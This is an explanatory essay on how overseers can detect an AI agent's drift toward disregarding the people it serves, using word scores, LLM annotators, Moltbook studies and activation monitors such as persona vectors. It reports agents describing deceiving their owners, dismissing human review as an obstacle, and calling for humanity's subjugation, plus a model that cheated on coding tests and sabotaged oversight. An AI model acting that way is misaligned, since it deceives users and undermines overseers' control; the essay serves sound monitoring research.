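Some language models learn by predicting a missing word from the words on either side. Card, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, used such a model to look for metaphors that speakers only implied. They removed each mention of immigrants from its sentence, leaving, for instance, "the tendency of BLANK to flock together". The model then estimated how likely each word in its vocabulary was to fill the blank. They added up the probabilities for all the animal words to give the sentence an animal score, and did the same for vermin, cargo, disease, floods and machines.

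Three of the researchers checked the model's scores by judging whether an animal word would plausibly fit the blank in a sample of sentences. Their agreement with one another was 0.59 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and their ratings correlated strongly with the model's scores (r = 0.73). Because the check used animal words, it gives less support to the machine score, which would matter more for an agent.

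Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, adapted the method to measure how far a text presents a machine as human. They mask a term such as "the algorithm" and compare the probability that a human pronoun fills the blank with the probability that a non-human one does. The human pronouns are "he", "she", "him" and "her", and the non-human ones are "it" and "its". For a sentence s, the score is

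A(s) = log [P(human pronouns) ÷ P(non-human pronouns)]

where log is the natural logarithm. At a score of 0, the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely. At a score of 1, a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. The score for a longer text is the average over its sentences.

The note "Requeue Maria until the bank responds" becomes "Requeue BLANK until the bank responds". Suppose the model gives "him" a probability of 0.03, "her" 0.02 and "it" 0.60, with nothing for the other pronouns. The human pronouns total 0.05, so the score is log(0.05 ÷ 0.60), or about −2.5. This means "it" is 12 times as likely as a human pronoun in that position. For "Call Maria when the bank responds", the probabilities might be 0.30 for "him", 0.24 for "her" and 0.06 for "it", which gives a score of log(0.54 ÷ 0.06), or about 2.2. The agent uses Maria's name in both notes, but only the second is worded like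 a sentence about a person.

To apply the measure to people, the overseer only has to mask references to humans instead of machines and watch for a falling score. Cheng and colleagues describe anthropomorphism as the inverse of dehumanization, and they found that sentences about people, such as researchers and patients, scored much higher than sentences about software. The measure also takes little compute. They scored about a million sentences from research papers and news headlines in under ten hours on a single graphics processor.

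The measure can't detect the loss of a name, which matters a great deal in Maria's case. Because it removes the reference before scoring, "Maria is waiting for a refund" and "Ticket 4417 is waiting for a refund" become the same sentence and get the same score. An overseer would have to count names separately. Pronouns elsewhere in the sentence can also skew the score, because masking leaves them in place. In "Maria wants her money back", "her" remains and makes a human pronoun the obvious choice.

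Cheng and colleagues also note that the method depends on English pronouns and that "they" can refer to people or things, although they report that the scores still work for plurals. They warn that the scoring model learns from text in which writers don't treat everyone as fully human. They set this concern aside because they were scoring objects, but it applies when scoring people, since the model might give lower scores to sentences typical of writing about some groups, whatever the agent's disposition. Comparing the agent's notes about the same customers over time would reduce this problem but not remove it.

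### Sentiment and stance

Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text, and stance is the position it takes towards a named target. Two invented notes show how far apart they can be:

- "Maria has been lovely, and a few more kind words should keep her quiet until the quarter closes."
- "It is outrageous that the bank has left Maria without her money for five weeks."

Sentiment scoring would rate the first note as warm and the second as hostile. Scoring only the attitude toward Maria would reverse the ratings, because the agent treats her as something to manage in the first note and takes her side in the second.

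Real writing has the same problem. When Mendelsohn and Budak read liberal tweets with high scores for dehumanizing metaphors, some were sympathetic, such as one lamenting that "they hunt them like animals, they cage them like animals". Others quoted politicians in order to criticize them. An agent may also copy a colleague's insult into a case file, so a coder should record whose words each note contains.

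Commercial systems differ in how they handle this conflict. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* reports a test that included slurs in positive sentences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral moderation tool flagged the slurs anyway, while other systems tended to follow the overall sentiment. Both approaches would probably fail to flag the note about keeping Maria quiet, because it contains no slur and has a friendly tone.

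Stance is harder to label than subject matter. Card and colleagues' annotators agreed well on whether a passage was about immigration (alpha of 0.76) but less on whether it was for, against or neutral (0.48). The classifiers trained on their labels were about 90% accurate on subject and 65% on stance. Most stance errors confused a neutral passage with one that took a side.

For an agent's notes, a narrower question may be easier to answer consistently: does the agent treat something Maria wants or might suffer as a reason to act? It does in the angry note, but in the friendly one it treats her feelings only as something that might cause trouble. A monitor of tone alone would miss that difference, just as it would have missed the coming betrayals in online Diplomacy.

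### Language models as annotators

An overseer can also give a language model the coding scheme and ask it to label each note with a class, a target and a stance. Unlike a word list, a model can take account of context, quotation and implication. The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) tested four models in the 2025 revision of *Beyond Hate Speech*. They mixed 906 dehumanizing posts from a hate speech dataset with 906 others, so guessing would be right half the time. The other posts were a mix of hateful and harmless ones in one test, and in a harder test they were all hateful in some other way, such as threats or insults. The table gives each method's best accuracy.

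| Method | Against mixed posts | Against other hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 68.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Vermin concept vector | 53.5% | 55.1% |

These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever prompt worked best on the same posts. When the prompt contained no examples, Claude was only 68.8% accurate against mixed posts. The best result also counted only the posts that Claude called "blatant". When Saffari and colleagues included the posts it called "subtle", accuracy with the same prompt fell to 66.3%. The dataset's definition centres on terms such as "leeches" and "rats", so some of the extra posts may have been dehumanizing in a broader sense. Either way, the test is weak evidence about notes like "ticket 4417", because nearly all of them would be subtle cases.

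The errors also varied by target group. The models tended to mislabel other hate speech about gay men, Chinese people and trans people as dehumanizing, and to miss actual dehumanization of refugees, immigrants and South Asians. An overseer using such a model could get more false alarms about an agent's dealings with some customers than with others.

Assenmacher and colleagues collected labels for 16,000 posts and compared 14 detection methods. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt improved performance by an average of 12%, and models trained on the new labels did better than models that were only given examples in the prompt.

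The models in the table date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much more reliable at labelling text in general. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers. The recent models agreed with attentive humans about as often as humans agreed with one another. When models disagreed about a text, humans usually did too.

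This comparison is less reassuring when humans agree poorly, because a model can then match people and still produce labels that another careful reader would dispute. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), human annotators reached an alpha of only 0.38 on whether a text was evaluative at all, and 0.19 at most on "Judgement", the category for evaluations of people's character and conduct. The crowd workers who labelled metaphors for Mendelsohn and Budak reached 0.32, while the two researchers, who had written the instructions, reached 0.67.

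Much of that disagreement comes from vague rules, which an overseer can fix. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying an unclear set of instructions raised agreement among humans and between humans and models. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues' two annotators began with a kappa of 0.40 and reached 0.87 after discussing their disagreements and labelling the sentences again. Part of that gain may have come from the two annotators settling on shared habits that a third reader wouldn't follow.

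An overseer who switches to a newer annotator model should also relabel the old notes with it. Otherwise, differences in how the two models label notes could look like a change in the agent.

### When mechanistic language is ordinary science

Mechanistic framing particularly needs a clear rule, because much of science describes people in mechanical terms. A psychologist may write that working memory has a limited capacity without denying that people have feelings. An agent could also easily describe a customer with terms used for language models, such as "training data" and "hallucination".

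In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) uses the title term for the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model. Capraro accepts that some comparisons are fair, since people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. The bias begins when someone treats these partial similarities as a general account of the mind and ignores the body, emotions and responsibility to others.

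Capraro distinguishes this belief from dehumanization because the belief need not involve hostility or deny anyone's worth, and people can hold it about themselves. It could still have consequences. For example, Capraro proposes that talk of inputs and outputs could crowd out questions about a person's reasons and responsibility. Capraro notes that there is no direct evidence yet on how common the belief is or what effects it has. These hypotheses are also about how people see one another, so applying them to an agent's notes is a further extrapolation.

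It does suggest a workable rule, which is to count a comparison as mechanistic framing only when it replaces or dismisses a person's reasons, feelings or claims. Three invented notes show the difference:

- "People often fill gaps in memory with what usually happens, so check the delivery date." This is ordinary psychology, and the agent uses it to help.
- "The customer is hallucinating a promise we never made." This may only mean that she is mistaken, so the coder needs to see whether the agent checked.
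- "Her distress is just pattern completion, so no reply is needed." This counts, because the comparison becomes a reason to ignore her.

A word list that included "hallucinating" and "pattern completion" would not distinguish between the last two. A masked-word score for machines might rise for both too, even though only one dismisses the customer outright. Wording also depends on the task. An agent that moves from answering complaints to summarizing neuroscience papers will write about people more mechanically from the first day, so the overseer should compare it with other agents doing the same work.

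## How agents ordinarily talk about humans: the evidence from Moltbook

To judge whether one agent's wording is unusual, an overseer needs to know how agents normally write about people. The largest public record comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment and vote, and humans can read along. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, which prompts them at intervals to read the feed and respond. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), they also work elsewhere, for example as personal assistants or coding agents.

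Agents on Moltbook often call their owners "my human", a phrase that would look odd in a retailer's case notes. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found it in about 9.4% of the roughly 129,000 posts and comments from the site's first three and a half days. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of those messages, so the share among original messages may differ. The phrase can be affectionate. One agent quoted in *Autoreflection* (2026) wrote, "My human gives me AUTONOMY", and explained that the two of them updated its memory files together whenever it kept making the same mistake. Agents may have picked up the phrase from their files, since OpenClaw's template for notes about the user once had the heading "About Your Human".

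### General claims about humans

Xu and colleagues studied what agents write about humans as a group. Their archive, which they exported on April 9, 2026, contained 1,084,831 posts and 1,111,020 comments by 103,408 agents. They searched for sentences that contained a label such as "humans" or "human beings" and matched a pattern typical of generalizations, such as "humans tend to" or "why do humans always". After removing cryptocurrency posts and link-heavy promotion, they had 17,343 sentences from 14,729 posts. GPT-5.1, given each sentence and its post, classified 10,943 of the sentences as general claims about humans.

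The researchers left out sentences whose only label was "people", since agents also use the word for one another, as in "the right people are posting real things". Otherwise, agents' complaints about other agents would have counted as complaints about humans. As a result, the study misses claims about humans that refer to them only as "people".

GPT-5.1 assigned 5,248 of the 10,943 claims to one of four dimensions on which people commonly judge others. Both percentages in the table are shares of those 5,248 claims.

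| Dimension | All judgements | Negative judgements | Typical negative claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 68.5% | 53.4% | Humans are slow, forgetful or unable to check an agent's work |
| Autonomy | 13.2% | 8.2% | Humans are predictable and only think they are free |
| Morality | 9.2% | 7.0% | Humans demand values from agents that they don't live by |
| Friendliness | 9.1% | 4.5% | Humans expect service but withhold care and trust |

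Negative judgements made up 73.1% of the 5,248 claims, and 78% of the claims about competence. Of the remaining 5,695 claims, most were descriptive, such as "Humans have been debating consciousness for millennia", and 85% were neutral. GPT-5.1 judged tone fairly reliably. When it and the majority of three human annotators chose the same dimension for a claim, they also agreed 88% of the time on whether the claim was negative, neutral or positive.

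A negative claim about humans need not be hostile. One example, "Humans are surprisingly bad at source memory", could come from a psychology textbook. Only 81 of the 10,943 claims used crude labels such as "wetware brains" or "biological minds". But a low opinion of human competence could matter more to an overseer than an insult. An agent that treats people as unable to check its work can use that as a reason to avoid their checks, and Xu and colleagues found agents making this argument.

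These percentages describe the tone of general claims about humans, which were uncommon. The sentences came from 14,729 posts, or 1.4% of all posts in the archive. The search did not cover remarks about individuals, so it would have missed a note calling Maria "a source of friction".

The negative claims came from many accounts. The ten most prolific agents wrote only 17.1% of the negative claims about competence. But one person can run many agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers traced Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts. There may therefore be far fewer independent sources than agents.

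### A high rate with no clear trend

Xu and colleagues also divided the claims into ten-day periods. The negative share stayed between about 40% and 46%, with no clear trend. They describe this series as covering the four dimensions, but 73.1% of the claims in those dimensions were negative, so the series probably covers all 10,943 claims. Negative claims from both groups make up roughly 42% of that total, which fits the series.

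This is a problem for any alarm triggered by the level of negative wording. An alarm set at 30% would have gone off in every period and one set at 50% in none, so an overseer could not have used either to tell whether anything had changed.

Suppose that 45% of one agent's general claims about humans are negative from its first day, because its owner asked for a sarcastic character. Another agent's rate rises from 5% to 25% in a month. An alarm set at 40% flags the sarcastic agent and misses the one whose wording changed. Comparing each agent with its own past would flag the second agent instead. However, it would miss an agent that had a bad attitude towards people from the start, which is dangerous even though it isn't drift.

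The steady average doesn't show that individual agents were steady. Some may have become more negative while others became less so, or new agents may have replaced old ones. Li found that 75.4% of the agents that at first seemed to post on their own later disappeared from the data. The series also covers little more than ten weeks, which is too short to rule out slow change.

### Hostile posts

In a separate search, Xu and colleagues looked for posts that mentioned hostility to humans and read the results. Because they were looking for hostility, this search can't show how common it was. They sorted what they found into four families.

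In one family of posts, agents treat their owners as people to manipulate. One agent recommended running a computer's fan at full speed whenever "my human walks into the room", so the owner would think the agent was hard at work. Other agents praised the idea, and one added that it paused before answering complex requests because quick replies "feel cheap". These may all be jokes or inventions, since nobody checked whether the agents had done any of this. But the posts show that an agent can describe deceiving its owner in the same friendly terms that other agents use to express affection.

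Posts in another family dismiss human review as slow, inattentive or merely for show, and propose systems that can carry on without it. This obstacle framing is the family most relevant to agents at work, where people often have to approve what an agent does. Posts in a further family describe human thought as outdated and imagine workflows without people. The most extreme posts set agents against humans and call for humanity's subjugation or removal.

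### Whether labels spread

Insulting labels could become more common if agents copied them from one another. Xu and colleagues ran a small test of this on 36 posts that used labels such as "meatbags" and drew comments. Commenters on 11 of these posts used a label of the same kind. Five of those commenters had never used one before, but the researchers don't report how many commenters used one in total.

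People who reply to a post often repeat its words, and agents may do the same without adopting them. The test also had no comparison group, such as comments on similar posts without the labels. The test shows that agents sometimes repeat a dehumanizing label, but not that they keep using it.

An agent would usually need to store a label to keep using it. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the files and software behind one typical agent and found that OpenClaw discards what the agent reads on Moltbook after each session unless the agent chooses to write it to a memory file.

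Two broader studies also suggest that hostility is short-lived. *MoltNet* (2026), which covered 148,000 agents over a month, found that hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies, but agents rarely escalated a quarrel and usually disengaged. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) found that negative posts drew more replies than others, but the replies were mostly neutral, and there was little evidence that negativity spread from one day to the next. Both studies measured emotion in general, so they may have missed a calm but contemptuous label that agents passed on.

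Approving replies are weak evidence too, because an agent that applauds a hostile post may just be following instructions to be sociable. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a post that urged AI systems to overthrow humanity. One agent replied several times with the same message, which praised the post's "insightful architecture" and asked how it would handle heavy traffic. Moltbook instructs agents to "upvote generously", and Dube and colleagues judged that 47.9% of 2.8 million comments had little substance.

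### Persona files, staging and spam

On OpenClaw, an agent's owner can ask for hostility in SOUL.md, a file that describes the agent's character. The software places this file near the start of the prompt every time the agent runs. The file that Dube and colleagues examined included lines such as "Have opinions" and "You're becoming someone". Instructions, tools and files took up about 25,300 tokens (words or parts of words) in that agent's prompt, compared with about 200 for a typical post it might answer.

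Dube and colleagues conclude that these files largely determine what agents write. They did not test this by changing the files, and the length of a text is a poor measure of its influence. *MoltNet* also gives some reason to doubt the conclusion, because it reports that agents' posts matched their declared personas only weakly and that the match weakened as the agents interacted more.

Still, a persona file is a likely source of some of the worst posts. One post calling for the enslavement of humanity is full of bugles, muskets and bayonet charges, which sounds more like an assigned character than an opinion the agent formed through its work. An agent that writes this way because its owner told it to hasn't drifted. If the owner adds the character later, the agent's wording will change suddenly. A company can check for this by keeping a record of edits to the persona file, but researchers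 studying Moltbook usually can't see those files.

Humans may also have prompted or written some posts directly. Li looked for signs of this in the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes agents on a schedule, so an agent working alone should post at fairly regular intervals. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. The result was below 0.5 for 15.3% of these agents, which suggests they were acting on their own, and above 1 for 54.8%, which suggests human involvement.

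Li concludes that the anti-human manifestos came overwhelmingly from agents with signs of human prompting. After a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents, the agents that posted irregularly came back first, as one would expect if their owners were more involved. But we can't tell from timing who wrote a given post, and irregular posters were no more likely than others to write the promotional or artificial-sounding content that Li also took as a sign of human influence.

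Some anti-human wording was spam. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) found 5,295 posts from January 31, 2.3% of the 228,684 in its dataset, that offered to trade votes and included the slogan "No more humans". They came from two accounts, probably run by a single operator, and 4,999 of them appeared within one minute. A monitor that counted every post would have recorded a sudden rise in hostility. Counting each distinct text only once would have removed nearly all of that rise.

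### Comparison with human writing

People complain about human nature too, so the negative rate on Moltbook is hard to interpret without a human baseline. Xu and colleagues did not apply their method to human writers or to agents' claims about other agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of identity claims on Moltbook, acknowledges the same gap as an important limitation.

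Results also depend heavily on what a study counts. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied nine days of posts and comments and found 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment. Xu and colleagues counted only general claims, and some of their searches were for statements about what humans are not or do not do, which may favour criticism. An agent that thanks its owner every day and once remarks that humans forget things could look friendly in the first study and negative in the second.

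*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) provides a human baseline for language in general. It compares 73,899 posts and comments on Moltbook with 189,838 on Reddit, all from five communities that exist on both sites, with subjects such as philosophy, trading and personal confessions. For each text, it measures the share of words that belong to various categories.

| Word category | Agents' posts compared with humans' | Agents' comments compared with humans' |
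|---|---|---|
| Anger | 77% lower | 81% lower |
| Social words | 31% lower | 28% lower |
| "We" and similar words | 111% higher | 42% higher |
| "They" and similar words | No significant difference | 72% lower |

Goyal and colleagues describe the agents' language as emotionally flat and socially detached. The differences remained when they limited the influence of the most active accounts. The study covers only two weeks and does not separately analyze wording about humans, but it suggests that a detached style is normal for agents. An overseer who finds an agent's notes cold on first reading has therefore learned little about that agent.

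Anger also looks like a poor warning sign, because agents used few angry words even though most of their judgements of human competence were negative. This resembles the indifference that Haslam associates with mechanistic dehumanization more than the disgust behind animal slurs.

The pronouns are harder to interpret. Outgroup framing sets "we" against "they", but these agents used "we" more and, in comments, "they" much less. "We" might mean agents, an agent and its owner, or everyone in the discussion, and it's impossible to tell which from word counts. The lower use of "they" may be partly due to a more formal style, because agents used fewer pronouns and other function words overall.

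### Drift in closed groups of agents

Wang and colleagues argue that agents' safety will tend to decline if they keep learning from text they produce themselves, with no correction from humans. Their argument starts with a limit on what such agents can learn. Let π* stand for human standards of safe output and Θₜ for the agents' parameters after t rounds of training. Then

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

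where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Training on their own output can preserve what the agents have learned about human standards, but can't add to it.

The expected decline comes from sampling, since the inequality alone allows the two sides to be equal. If a safe response has probability p, a training set of N samples will contain no examples of it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. A response that occurs once in 1,000 outputs has about a 37% chance of being absent from a set of 1,000. If it is absent, nothing in the next round of training directly preserves it, so it may become rarer still. Agents that seldom needed to consider who an unusual action might hurt could lose the habit this way.

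Wang and colleagues ran groups of agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 20 rounds. They tested each round with 50 harmful requests, along with text designed to stop the model from refusing. When the agents learned by reinforcement learning, which updates their parameters, the average harmfulness of their answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. When they instead accumulated shared memories, harmfulness rose less, but their accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell more.

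The agents' starting score was 3.6, so the attacks often worked before the agents had learned anything from one another. The test also measured resistance to attack, which is quite different from how an agent treats a customer during ordinary work. Moltbook's agents have owners who write their persona files and can prompt their posts, although Wang and colleagues present the site as an example of a closed society. Reading the feed doesn't retrain these agents either, so the result is more relevant to agents trained on other agents' output than to those on Moltbook.

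Wang and colleagues measured changes in the agents' behaviour but did not track how the agents referred to people. Xu and colleagues studied how agents on Moltbook referred to people but had no record of the agents' other work, so their data can't show whether an agent that called humans slow and forgetful went on to treat its owner any worse.

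## Reading attitude from a model's activations

Readers of Moltbook could not tell from an agent's posts whether its view of humans had changed or its owner had asked it to play a hostile character. A developer can also examine the model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes before writing each word. Some patterns in these numbers accompany traits such as malice or empathy. If one of these patterns strengthened before the agent's wording or conduct changed, it would warn an overseer earlier than the notes do.

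### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called activations. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has 3,584 activations per token at each layer. Activations depend on everything the model has read so far, whereas the model's parameters stay the same until someone retrains it.

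A list of 3,584 numbers marks a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. Moving along a direction in this space changes many of the numbers at once in fixed proportions, as moving north-east on a map changes both coordinates. If a model's activations lie further along some direction when it writes rudely than when it writes politely, an overseer can use their position along that direction as a score for rudeness.

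Researchers can also add a direction to the activations while the model is writing, which is called steering. If this makes a polite model rude, the direction affects the model's behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

### How to build a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, showed how to get from a plain description of a trait to a direction. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, applied the method to eight traits in a small Llama model. For empathy, the steps were as follows:

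1. A language model wrote five pairs of opposing instructions. In one pair, the first asked for "deep understanding" and the other for "detachment".
2. It also wrote 40 situations that would bring out the trait, such as a close friend losing a job.
3. The Llama model responded to every situation under every instruction, which gave 400 answers.
4. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for empathy. The researchers kept empathetic answers that scored above 50 and detached answers that scored below 50.
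5. They averaged the activations over each answer, then over each group of answers, and subtracted one group's average from the other's.

The result is the persona vector. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the last step as

v = (1 ÷ |D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1 ÷ |D⁻|) Σ h(x)

where D⁺ is the set of answers that show the trait, D⁻ is the set that do not, and |D⁺| and |D⁻| are the numbers of answers in them. The first sum runs over D⁺ and the second over D⁻. For each answer x, h(x) is the average activation over its tokens at one layer.

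To score a new piece of text, the overseer takes the model's activation a and measures how far it extends along v. This is the projection:

s = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖

The dot product a · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. With only two dimensions, v might be (3, 4), which has length 5. An activation of (2, 1) would then score (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2. An activation of (5, 5) would score 7 because it lies further in the direction of the trait.

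### What the projection predicts

Chen and colleagues tested vectors for evil, sycophancy (flattering agreement) and hallucination. They measured the projection onto each vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and compared it with the trait score of the answer. The correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.83, mostly because some prompts encouraged the trait and others discouraged it. Among prompts of the same type, the correlations were weaker.

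That is a serious weakness for detecting drift. An overseer can read the prompt to see that an owner has told an agent to be cruel. It is harder to notice a small change in attitude under the same instructions, and the high correlations are little evidence that activations would reveal one.

Karny and colleagues' validation has a similar limit, because it did not involve later behaviour. They had a language model write prompts asking for each trait at levels from 1 to 5, then checked how well the level explained the projection score. The level explained 34% of the variation for hallucination and between 73% and 90% for empathy, toxicity and three other traits, which shows that the score follows what a prompt asks for. They also found that shorter prompts produced larger scores even when the meaning was the same. An agent whose notes shrink from "Maria, who is waiting for a refund" to "ticket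 4417" could therefore score differently just because the notes are shorter.

A larger model shows a similar result over a very short interval. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories the model had written about characters with those emotions. On eight test prompts, the vectors' values just before the answer correlated at 0.87 with their values during its first 20 tokens, compared with only 0.59 for values at the end of the user's message. The model had apparently prepared the tone of its reply before starting it, but a lead of 20 tokens is too short for a human overseer to act on.

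Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new examples, gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues compared activations on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, so differences between prompts can't explain the result. The shift along each vector correlated with how strongly the fine-tuned model's answers showed the trait, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. But the researchers chose many of the training sets to produce strong traits, so the shifts were probably larger than those an overseer would need to catch.

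### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched for whatever had changed inside a model, rather than starting with a trait named in advance as Chen and colleagues did. Wang's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad examples, such as wrong advice about car maintenance, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions too.

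To find the change, they used a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns to break activations down into many directions, or features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They gave the model the same 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, ranked the features by how much their activity had increased, and steered the original model with the top 1,000. Ten of these controlled misbehaviour most strongly.

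The most powerful feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it "toxic persona". Strengthening it made normal GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Its activation also increased more in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one.

The feature rose at a lower proportion of bad examples than the misalignment score from the ordinary test did. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on each mixture of good and bad examples, so this is a comparison between models, not over time in one model. With only 5% bad examples, the feature was already substantially more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score became noticeable at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

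So the lead was measured by the amount of bad training data. Nobody saw the feature rise in one model and then watched that model get worse over the following weeks. A developer who keeps adding the same kind of data might get a real warning. If training stopped at 5%, an alarm could be false or reveal a fault that the 44 questions missed.

In one case, the same misalignment test missed a fault in another model, which Wang and colleagues had trained to cheat on coding problems. The model scored 0% on the test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before, and other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight.

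The researchers acknowledge that this search was fairly easy because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, could readily produce it, and were comparing a model with itself after brief training. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features still appeared in the top 100. However, they still needed a test for the known behaviour to work out which of those features mattered.

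Sarcasm is also likely to cause false alarms. Several of the ten features respond to satire or to instructions to play a sarcastic assistant, and some owners on Moltbook presumably want a sarcastic agent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Such features might detect an agent that fantasizes about enslaving people, but they seem less suited to detecting one that leaves Maria's refund unpaid because "every dollar matters".

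### Drift during a conversation

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, followed activations over the course of a conversation. They had three open models play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. They then subtracted the mean of these characters from the model's average when it was behaving normally:

Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean over the played characters

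A high projection means the model is acting like the assistant its developer trained, while a low one means it has moved towards some other character, which may be harmless.

The researchers used other language models to simulate users and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing help, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

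Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the assistant came before harmful answers. They paired each of the 275 characters with ten harmless questions, recorded the projection during these 2,750 opening exchanges, and then continued each exchange separately with 440 different harmful requests. The projection in the first turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers in the second (absolute values of 0.39 to 0.52). Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the character. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

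Most of this movement is a response to the user's latest message, not a lasting change in attitude. That message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. In another conversation, Qwen 3 32B started out playing a broker of inside information and moved back towards the assistant role after several ordinary how-to questions. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

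The researchers could also prevent the movement. At several layers, they set a minimum τ for the projection:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. The formula raises the projection of h onto v to τ if it is below τ, and otherwise changes nothing. This intervention cut harmful answers to a set of manipulative prompts by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four tests of ability, which is some evidence that the axis helps cause the harmful answers.

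The axis would be a poor fit for the retailer's agent, for two reasons. First, refund processing consists of bounded, practical tasks, and such tasks kept the models at the assistant end of the axis, so an agent might neglect Maria while its projection looked normal. Second, the conversations that went wrong often became warmer. Qwen told one increasingly isolated user, "I will be with you forever". The axis picked this up, but a monitor watching for cold or insulting language would have missed it.

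Long agent sessions may differ from Lu and colleagues' short conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift from the text alone, by asking models the same 25 questions at 12 points in a real coding session of 1,242 turns. Drift was common across the 23 models but varied widely. It often appeared early rather than building up, and it persisted after the software compressed the earlier conversation. The scores measure how much the answers still sounded like an assistant's, but not whether anyone fared worse.

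A single axis may also be too simple. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared Qwen3 before and after fine-tuning on insecure code, and concluded that a model's representations of characters can change in more complex ways than all shifting in the same direction.

### Vectors close to contempt

No one appears to have published a vector for contempt towards people, hostility to humans as a group, or dehumanization. Zeng and colleagues assembled one of the broadest collections so far, with 53 traits. It includes evil, anger, apathy, impoliteness and empathy, but none of those three.

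Several other studies come close. Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors include one for "hostile", but it has no particular target, so it could respond to hostility towards a bank as much as towards Maria. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) built a vector for altruism. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) built one for self-preservation and found that it was related to risky behaviour when a model was under threat. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) steered features associated with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and concluded that a model's tendencies to exploit and to deceive are separable. Instrumental framing raises a similar concern, that a model might exploit people without deceiving them.

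The nearest match is a direction for putting a person's need ahead of the task. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, used scenarios such as a model collecting coins while someone nearby is harassed. Claude and GPT-4 wrote 50 pairs of responses, each with one response that prioritized human wellbeing and one that prioritized efficiency. For each of three small models, Cadile derived a direction from 35 pairs and tested it on the other 15.

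At the best layers, the directions separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly. In the model Phi-3, this was still true after Cadile removed 41 words such as "compassion" from the test texts, so the direction did not depend on those words.

The link to behaviour is much weaker. Phi-3's projections had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings of empathy, but on only 12 responses. Directions from the other two models gave correlations of −0.06 and 0.18 on the same responses, so an overseer would have to find and test a new direction for each model. Every projection was also negative, which led Cadile to suggest that the direction measures a lack of focus on the task. If so, an efficient agent might look uncaring just because it was focused on its task.

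### How to build and test a vector for disregard

The most useful trait to measure in the retailer's agent would be disregard, which means treating what a person wants or suffers as no reason to act. Contempt is easier to recognise, but an agent can neglect people without holding them in contempt.

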